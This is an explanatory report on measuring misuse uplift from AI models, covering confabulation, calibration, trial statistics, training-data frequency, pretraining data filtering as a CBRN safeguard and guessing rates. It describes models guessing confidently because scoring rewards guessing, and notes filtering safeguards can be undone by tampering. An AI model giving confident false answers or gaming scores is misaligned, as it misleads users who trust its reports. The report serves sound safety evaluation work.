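# Uneven AI competence across specialized fields and how it affects the assessment of misuse risk

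## What misuse uplift means and why uneven competence complicates it

Misuse uplift is the extra ability that access to an AI model gives someone who wants to cause serious harm. Developers and governments study it mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks. Several developers have committed to adding safeguards once a model crosses a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Uplift is hard to measure because models' competence is uneven. A model may handle one specialized field well and a neighbouring one badly, but its prose reads much the same in both.

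### How a language model learns, and why it can sound sure when it is wrong

A language model is a program that learns patterns from text and uses them to produce more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes how developers build one in stages. They first gather a huge amount of text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model makes predictions about that text, mainly the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers make the model useful by rewarding answers that people like or that an automatic check can confirm, and penalizing the rest.

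Next-word prediction favours likely text, which may be false. For example, a wrong date fits into a biography as smoothly as the right one. A false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one is called a confabulation, or more commonly a "hallucination". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, traces confabulation to the basic design of these models and says it matters most in long, open-ended answers and specialist subjects.

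Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still guess after post-training because tests reward guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that sometimes answers "I don't know". When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

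How closely a model's confident tone matches its accuracy depends on how one measures it. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, and checked the answers for hedges such as "I think" or "might". They found no hedges in 75.3% of the wrong answers. The models also answered specialist questions wrongly more often than general ones (57.4% against 34.0%), but more than half of the specialist set comes from a test built around popular misconceptions, and most of the rest is clinical knowledge.

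Asking a model for the probability that its answer is right gives a somewhat better signal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for this probability on each answer. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, and higher confidence went with higher accuracy. But the models were most overconfident on hard material. On the hardest version of a task about guessing lifespans, their stated confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy 9.6%, while on science trivia they were underconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models attached to right answers and to wrong ones. Calibration also differed between developers in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence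 but was right about 82% of the time, whereas the confidence of Anthropic's model was close to its accuracy and slightly too high only when the testers buried the evidence. These findings don't let a reader judge a specialist answer by its tone.

Evaluators usually find a model's strengths with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that any model can take, scored by a set method. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and they show how uneven models' abilities are. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A well-known weakness of benchmarks is that a model may have seen the questions during training. Another is that tidy questions may not reflect the messiness of real work. A more basic problem for assessing misuse is that benchmarks don't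 test people using the model.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The baseline is usually people with ordinary internet access and no AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study, applies the same idea to weapons planning. It counts only the gain over internet search, open literature and community forums, so information that a person could have found without the model is excluded.

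As a harmless example, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions about bicycle repair correctly. Then 200 people each get a broken bicycle to fix, half of them using the model and half using a search engine. If 60 people in each group succeed, the model provided zero uplift despite its high score, because the instructions could also be found with a search engine.

Something similar happened in an experiment on medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models from 2024. The rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People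 using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without them.

The transcripts show where the knowledge was lost. In 16 of the 30 conversations examined closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models suggested a little over two possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users picked the correct ones only slightly more often than chance. These figures can't be assumed to hold for current models, which are far stronger, but the experiment shows that a model with a near-perfect score can still give its users no uplift.

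It also shows that a model can make people perform worse, which the word "uplift" doesn't suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues against the word for that reason and recommends "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The paper also lists conflicting uses of "uplift". RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance; Britain's AI safety institute uses it for what bad actors could do; OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another.

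Baselines cause trouble as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, points out that search engines increasingly build AI into their results, and that people in a no-AI group can open a chatbot at home after hours. If the AI helps at all, both leaks make the groups more alike and the measured uplift too small. (One could reply that a search engine with AI in it is simply what people now have, in which case the baseline itself has moved.)

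### What a model can answer, what a person can do, and how much harm follows

People discussing AI misuse often conflate three quantities. Model ability is what a model gets right when tested alone, which benchmarks measure. Human performance is what a person achieves with access to the model, which can only be measured by an experiment with people. Harm is what happens in the world afterwards. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Both depend on many factors outside the model, such as how many people attempt misuse and how often someone stops them.

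Gupta and colleagues observed the gap between ability and performance. Reviewers sometimes judged the instruction in model-assisted plans equal to an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools in only one of the four weapon fields. These results concern written plans. Someone may still fail to carry out a highly rated plan, and someone who does carry one out may do more or less damage than they intended.

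### Why novices and experts gain differently

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field tested, but studies differ on how much training is allowed. For most of their fields, Gupta and colleagues sought people with at least one college-level course and no finished degree. For a laboratory trial it ran in 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site recruited mostly science and engineering undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience.

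Novices have the most to learn and so, in principle, the most to gain from a model, but they are also badly placed to use its help. Someone who has never straightened a buckled bicycle wheel does not know which details to mention, cannot tell a sensible instruction from a made-up one, and has no feel for how far to turn a spoke. That feel is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. A model that learns from text is mostly exposed to the part of a craft that somebody wrote down. Active Site compares success on biology benchmarks to memorizing a driver's manual, which is a poor predictor of how well someone will drive.

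An expert already has the tacit knowledge and can throw out bad advice, so a model's unevenness hinders her less. She also needs less help. A model might make her faster, or help her enter a neighbouring field where she is close to a novice herself. Even the gain in speed is uncertain. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks while they believed it was making them faster. Whether novices or experts gain more therefore has to be measured task by task. There is less evidence on experts, partly because expert teams are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, points out.

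### How to read a randomized trial

The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomized trial. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, so that the groups differ only by chance and by what the researchers give them. Suppose 200 novices each try to repair a bicycle. Of the 100 given a search engine, 20 succeed; of the 100 given a search engine and an AI model, 30 do. The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Here it is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5, where 1 would mean no effect. Chance alone could produce some gap, so researchers add a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. In this example it runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the model may have more than doubled people's chances of success, had no effect, or slightly reduced them. Because the interval contains 1, the result is not statistically significant, which reflects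 the trial's size as much as the model's quality. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If the true success rates are 20% and 30%, a trial with 100 people per group has a power of only a little more than one third. With 1,000 people per group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 1.8.

Estimates of uplift are even less certain when successes are rare. If 3 people in 100 succeed with the model and 2 in 100 without it, the ratio is again 1.5, but the interval stretches from roughly 0.3 to 9, and one lucky participant can change the ratio substantially. Long, difficult projects tend to produce such low counts. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore needs to be reported with the size of effect the study could have detected, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*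 offers a fuller check, under which a sound claim should specify the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison condition and the period of the study. Any broader claim needs further evidence. METR also cautions that a trial measures the model's ability and the participants' skill at using it in a single number, so participants who are slow to learn the tool may make a model look weaker than it would with practised users.

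### Two opposite mistakes

Some assessors treat strength in one area as proof of general danger. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score doesn't show that a novice with such a model could do a virologist's work, which involves more than answering questions correctly. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain in completed work.

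The reverse mistake is to take an error in one area as proof of safety. An expert who finds a serious error in a model's answer may conclude that nobody could do harm with the model. Yet the error may concern a step that the project does not need, or one that the user already understands. It may also result from how the prompt was worded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results depend heavily on the particular test examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a model cannot do something. The next model may not repeat the error, and even an attempt that fails because of it can cause harm.

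An assessor who wants to avoid both mistakes needs to answer three questions. Where are models weak, and can anyone predict those weaknesses without testing every subject? How do the weaknesses affect uplift, given that one failed step can ruin a long project but good help with the other steps may still be useful? And who is still hurt when a plan fails?

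## Predicting weak spots from how often a topic appears in training data

Assessors cannot test a model on every subject, so it would help to predict where the model is likely to be weak. One well-studied clue is training frequency, or how often a fact or topic appears in the model's training data. Models tend to be right about things that many documents mention and wrong about things that few do. Most facts fall into the second group, because a small number of people, places and ideas take up much of the internet. Researchers call the many that appear only a handful of times each the long tail.

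Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, attribute weak spots on rare topics to the way models learn. Each time a fact appears in the training text, the algorithm slightly adjusts the connections inside the model in its favour. A common fact may get thousands of these adjustments, which add up, while a rare fact gets only a few, which training on other material can later overwrite. The model then falls back on whatever is typical of the category. In their example, a model that has retained nothing about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France may guess that he was a peasant. Models therefore tend to confabulate more on rare topics.

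### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave an early and still persuasive demonstration in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, although the models they used are long out of date. For trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they used software to find what they called the relevant documents, which were all those in the training data that mentioned both Dante and Florence. A document can mention both without giving the answer, so they checked 300 of them by hand. They found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

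Even this rough count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the training data held about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it held about 10,000. Counting the documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, those simpler counts had no relation to accuracy. Text that connects the two names helps a model more than text that mentions only one of them.

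Perhaps questions about obscure things are just harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how people did on a second set of questions, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. So the rare questions were not more confusing or badly worded. (The comparison can't tell us whether people would find the rare facts harder to remember, which they surely would.)

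Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the training data. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again from scratch. The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few, since the original had already got most of those wrong. Having less training also made the second model slightly worse in general, but its losses on the well-documented questions were large. More frequent coverage in the training data therefore seems to cause higher accuracy, at least for trivia.

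Developers rarely publish their training data, so outside assessors usually can't count how often a topic appears in it. But in the same paper, Kandpal and colleagues compared five public text collections, which different groups had gathered in different ways, and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in all of them (the rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Public text can therefore serve as a rough guide to unpublished training data, though it would be misleading if a developer had bought or commissioned a lot of specialist material on one subject.

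### Names and wording

Counting how often a topic appears is difficult because many mentions are indirect. A newspaper report may name a football club once and then call it "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention in the English Wikipedia, direct or indirect, and trained small models of up to a billion parameters on the result. Their best models correctly answered 7.4% of a set of factual questions, but 66% of those where the subject and the answer often appeared together. A somewhat larger model trained on far more text scored 14.9% and 73%, and most of its advantage was on rare facts.

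Using the labels, the researchers also found that models learned a fact better when the text explicitly named the people and things involved. Two subjects with the same amount of text may therefore differ in how easy they are to learn. A specialist literature full of shorthand and assumed context could be harder for a model to learn from than its volume suggests, though this extrapolates from encyclopedia articles.

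Whether a model answers correctly also depends on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, changing only the name of the subject. One older model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but described Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, as an actor. Small changes in spelling or punctuation did little harm, but aliases and abbreviations often turned a right answer into a wrong one and occasionally did the reverse. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the particular name and also with the frequency of the subject under all its names combined. Models evidently carry some, but not all, of their knowledge over from one name to another. A wrong answer may therefore be a recall failure, in which the model has stored the fact but does not produce it when asked.

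### A formula for model size and topic frequency

Larger models retain more rare facts than smaller ones, so topic frequency alone can't show where a given model's weak spots begin. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from very broad, such as energy, with 8.6 million published works, to very narrow, such as school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. References suit this purpose because public databases can be searched to check whether each one is real.

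An automatic checker compared each reference's title, authors, year, place of publication and identifier with those databases. Matching details earned credit, contradicted details lost it, and details it could not assess counted as zero. A language model then rated whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The quality score, between 0 and 1, is the product of the two ratings. Smith co-founded the checking service, but his colleagues validated it without using his ratings. Its ratings matched those of human reviewers in 94.4% of cases, and it never passed an invented reference as real. All 17 disagreements involved real papers it had failed to confirm, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too low.

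The researchers fitted the formula to 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and is used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. Because the formula uses base-10 logarithms, each tenfold increase in P adds 1.48 to the sum in the brackets, and each tenfold increase in S adds 0.46. The sum starts from a constant, −5.19. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 0.5, a large negative sum gives a number close to 0, and a large positive sum gives a number close to 1.

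For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, on which OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works, the formula predicts a score of 0.81. The logarithm of 405 is 2.61, and multiplying it by 1.48 gives 3.86. The logarithm of 1.2 million is 6.08, and multiplying it by 0.46 gives 2.80. The sum of the two products minus 5.19 is 1.47, and the logistic function of 1.47 is 0.81. The other values below are calculated the same way, and all are predictions rather than measured scores.

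| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Model size affects the expected score more than topic frequency does. On these constants, making a model ten times larger raises its score as much as giving the topic about 1,600 times as many papers. The expected score reaches 0.5 at roughly 800 papers for the 405-billion-parameter model and roughly 220,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model would need far more papers than any of the 24 topics has. Weak spots therefore depend on both the model and the topic, and one model may do fairly well on a subject where another does very poorly.

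The rarest topics remain hard even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and had the highest overall score in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. A model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, if the formula held at that size. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier extrapolated that human-level accuracy on rare trivia would take more than a quintillion (a billion billion) parameters. The tasks differ, but the gap between the estimates is a reason not to plan around either.

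### Why the formula might have this shape

Smith and colleagues explain the formula in terms of signal and noise. They treat each fact a model stores as a direction in a space with N dimensions. The model could keep N facts perfectly separate by placing them at right angles to one another, but models store far more facts than that, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the model recalls one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact whose direction overlaps with it, and this is the noise. For random directions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. A bigger model therefore has less noise because it has more dimensions.

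The signal is how strongly the model has stored the fact, and it grows with the number of times the fact appeared in training. The model recalls the fact if the signal is stronger than the noise, so recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise. If the signal grows as a power of the fact's frequency, that frequency grows as a power of the number of papers S, and the number of dimensions grows as a power of the model's size P, then the ratio is a power of S multiplied by a power of P. Taking the logarithm gives the weighted sum of log P and log S inside the brackets. The weight on log S is small partly because a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts and seldom repeats old ones, so doubling the number of papers does much less than double the number of times any single fact appears.

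This explanation fits the data, but others might too. Smith and colleagues can't check the three power laws separately, because only their combined effect shows up in the scores. They chose the logistic function, which the theory does not require, because a score has to stay between 0 and 1.

One prediction of the account did hold up. If models recall the strongest signals first, small models should remember only the most famous papers, and larger models should also remember less famous ones. Among references that the checker confirmed as real, the median paper recalled by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

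The kind of error also changes along the curve. At the bottom, models fill in templates. The smallest model in the study produced nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years attached. Another small model gave "Smith" as a first author on all 24 topics. In the middle, models more often name a real paper but get some detail of it wrong. An assessor should probably worry more about the middle, because a mostly correct answer is harder to dismiss or correct than obvious filler.

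### How much weight the formula can bear

Model size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation in scores, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and frequency for 18. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences in training, because models with the same number of parameters differed by as much as 0.23 in quality. The study is correlational, since Smith and colleagues did not change any model's training data. They also could not see that data, so S is only an estimate of how often a topic appears in it, which only the developers could count. Nearly all of the models (37 of 38) did better on topics with more papers, and the median correlation was 0.55. But for DeepSeek V4 Pro the correlation was almost zero, apparently because it got most references right on most topics. As models improve, paper counts may separate only the rarest subjects from the rest.

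A bigger gap for judging misuse is that the study covers only scholarly references. A reference is a short, fixed string of facts, but carrying out a project requires procedural knowledge, which the researchers did not test. There is some reason to expect a similar pattern there. Badhe and colleagues place procedures and tacit knowledge in the long tail because people seldom write them down. They describe the same split in law, where models do well on standardized bar exams but invent answers about local statutes and the rules of lower courts. Still, the numbers in the table above should not be carried over to laboratory work or engineering. Models can also be strong in a specialist subject, as the expert-level virology scores in the previous section show.

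### Removing a subject on purpose

Weapons are a very different subject from trivia and reference lists, and the most direct causal test in a hazardous field comes from research on data filtering. Developers filter data as a safeguard, removing text about a dangerous subject before they train a model. Filtering also provides a clean test of whether training frequency predicts competence, because researchers can compare two models that differ in little except whether their training data covered the subject.

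O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text, so that any difference would come from content rather than quantity. They measured the effect with public exam questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves.

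On multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. The average over four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

The difference between the two versions is probably due partly to test-taking skill. A test-taker who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained. If so, the harder version is more accurate, and the filtered models had lost nearly all the knowledge the test could detect.

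In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical content rather than hazardous material because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to show any dangerous ability. One method deleted whole documents about medicine, and the other kept the documents but stopped the model from learning the medical words and phrases in them. With either method, their largest models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The second method slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and neither method noticeably hurt performance in other fields.

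The models trained on data with medicine filtered out still answered medical questions. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were coherent but entirely false, such as one that gave cancer and heart disease as explanations for dry lips. Filtering removed the models' knowledge of the subject but preserved much of their fluency.

### Does a larger model fill the gap?

Experiments so far suggest that larger models do not make up for missing text, even though they learn more from each example. When Rathi and Radford filtered training data word by word, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. In both cases, the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew.

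In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed one broad and sensitive class of proteins from the training data and built models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced ability on the removed class, especially in larger models, because ability on that class improves more slowly with size in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. Ability on other proteins stayed nearly the same. On one prediction task, going from the smallest model to the largest gave filtered models 36% of the usual gain on the removed class and 99% of it on everything else. The 36% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and the researchers trained each model only once. They also point out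 that nobody yet has a way to convert such scores into a level of risk.

None of these models is nearly as large as a leading commercial system. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question. An assessor who relies on a gap in a very large model's training data is therefore extrapolating from smaller models, and the error could be in either direction.

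The breadth of the gap in training data also seems to matter. According to the same review, filtering out an entire domain of science or engineering has produced more durable safeguards than filtering out a niche topic. The review also cites evidence that models can infer knowledge from indirect information scattered through their training data, which may partly explain the difference. A model trained on a whole field except for one topic can perhaps work out some of what was left out.

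In proteins, though, Maiwald and colleagues found little sign of this. When they removed only part of the sensitive class, the loss of capability stayed mostly within that part, and the related proteins that remained did not make up for it. Text may behave differently because textbooks, unlike protein sequences, state general principles from which a reader can work out particular cases. If so, a model is less likely to be weak on a rare topic in a well-documented field than on an equally rare topic with no well-documented neighbours. Counting only the papers on the topic itself would not reveal this difference.

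All three teams also studied tampering with filtered models. Their results suggest that filtering can withstand tampering for longer than safeguards added after training, but that it can still be undone.

### Information in the prompt

How often a topic appears in training data is a much poorer guide to how well a model can use text in the prompt than to what it can recall unaided. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, even though they had never learned the subject. Kandpal and colleagues had found the same with trivia, where models given a paragraph containing the answer improved most on the rarest questions. Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents while it answers, also relies on the ability to use supplied text. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Maiwald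 and colleagues tested information in the prompt, so the question is open for medicine and proteins.

Whether this adds to the danger depends on what the person could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect limited uplift where a person could use the same search tool directly. That is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when they can find a specialist text and can't follow it, because the model can explain the text and help them apply it.

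Even that help has limits. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases although the prompt described the patient's relevant signs. The models lacked the background knowledge or diagnostic skill to draw the right conclusion from those signs.

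## When rarity does not mean incompetence

Training frequency helps predict which questions a model will get wrong, but it doesn't explain why. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. An assessor needs to distinguish the two because a model that failed to recall a stored fact may produce it the next time someone asks, while a model that never stored it would have to look it up or work it out.

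*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B, a small model now long out of date. The model correctly completed a sentence about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise with "mathematics". When asked directly what his field was, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

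In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two causes. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and prepared ten questions about each. Two questions test storage by giving the model the passage in which the fact appears, cut off just before the answer, and having it either continue the passage or answer a question about it. Four test recall without the passage. Two of them follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The last four are multiple-choice versions.

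Each of 13 models answered the questions eight times with reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering, and eight times without. A model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. It has stored a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions without reasoning, and it knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles.

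| Profile | Stored? | Passes all four recall questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with reasoning |
| Storage failure | No | No, even with reasoning |
| Inference without storage | No | Only with reasoning |

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly and still missed 11–12% when they reasoned first. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were recall failures. Smaller models stored fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts and the largest 23%, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors as the models grew.

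The researchers then compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, a gap of about 21 points. The link between rarity and error that Kandpal and colleagues found remains, but for these facts it now comes mostly from differences in recall.

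Some of the gap between "stored" and "known" comes from the scoring. A fact counts as stored with one pass out of two, but a single failure out of four makes it count as not known. Someone who asks once needs only one right answer, which the model may give even for a fact scored as not known. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more reliable because both are scored the same way.

The study's reliance on Wikipedia is a bigger limitation. Developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in their training data, so even its least-viewed pages are much better covered than a fact that appears in a few specialist papers. Storage failures may be much more common for obscure scholarly references like those Smith and colleagues asked for. The study's facts were also single-step, so the 95–98% storage figure can't be assumed to hold for specialist fields, let alone practical skills.

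### What reasoning recovers

In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which cut the gap between the two from about 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5's deficit on reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

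Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored, much as a person trying to remember a name may think about where they heard it. This would explain why reasoning helps even with a question about where a band first played, which leaves nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) also found that reasoning brought out answers to simple questions that were otherwise effectively unreachable. But when a model invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

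Models may also reason in a way that suits mathematics better than recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions and found that their default reasoning was not the best they could do for recall. A test at default settings can therefore underestimate what a model has stored.

### What a hint recovers

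Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for recall failures by giving models the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer and letting them continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token made every model less accurate.

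A hint also gives information away. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. To account for this, the researchers took four of the models and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. They tried both openings on both questions, matching them so that the model had considered the right and wrong openings about equally likely. If the hint only narrowed the choice, the model should have continued either opening with equal confidence. It continued the right one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

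That is decent evidence that the models had stored some of the answers, though it is weak evidence about any one fact. The method works only as a diagnostic test, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. When the researchers had one model try many openings on its own, it improved little, because it usually chose its own wrong opening.

### Why wrong answers still read well

The same experiments help explain why errors stay fluent. In the model that Sok and colleagues examined most closely, uncertainty was highest at the first token of an answer and then dropped sharply. Once the model has started on a wrong name, the rest of the name and the sentence around it follow easily. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, models had been less certain of the wrong answer's first token roughly 60–85% of the time, depending on the model and the test. But readers can't see this uncertainty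 in the text, because it is recorded only in the model's internal probabilities.

A model doesn't reliably hedge more on rare subjects. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of Llama 2's errors by type. For the least popular subjects, 28 of 51 errors were wrong names or terms and 12 were expressions of uncertainty. For the most popular subjects, 28 of 51 were wrong names or terms and 9 were expressions of uncertainty.

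Scoring rules encourage models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty, as the first section explained. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, an influential programming test, gives a wrong fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

### How often models guess

Some tests now measure guessing directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs on leading models. The questions have short, exact answers and cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models get no search tools and are instructed that not answering is better than answering wrongly. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

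The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate", but "guessing rate" is a plainer name:

guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave false answers to 59% of those questions, and declined or gave partial answers to the rest.

By fall 2026 the firm was using a revised set of 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, and the Google models ran at high effort.

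| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, so a little under 5% of its responses were false. The firm also publishes an index, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. Claude Opus 5.5's index of 48 and its guessing rate imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave about four times as many false answers.

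When a model declines to answer instead of guessing, its user knows which points to check elsewhere and doesn't have to discover them alone. A low guessing rate is generally good, but it would also make a model more useful to someone planning harm.

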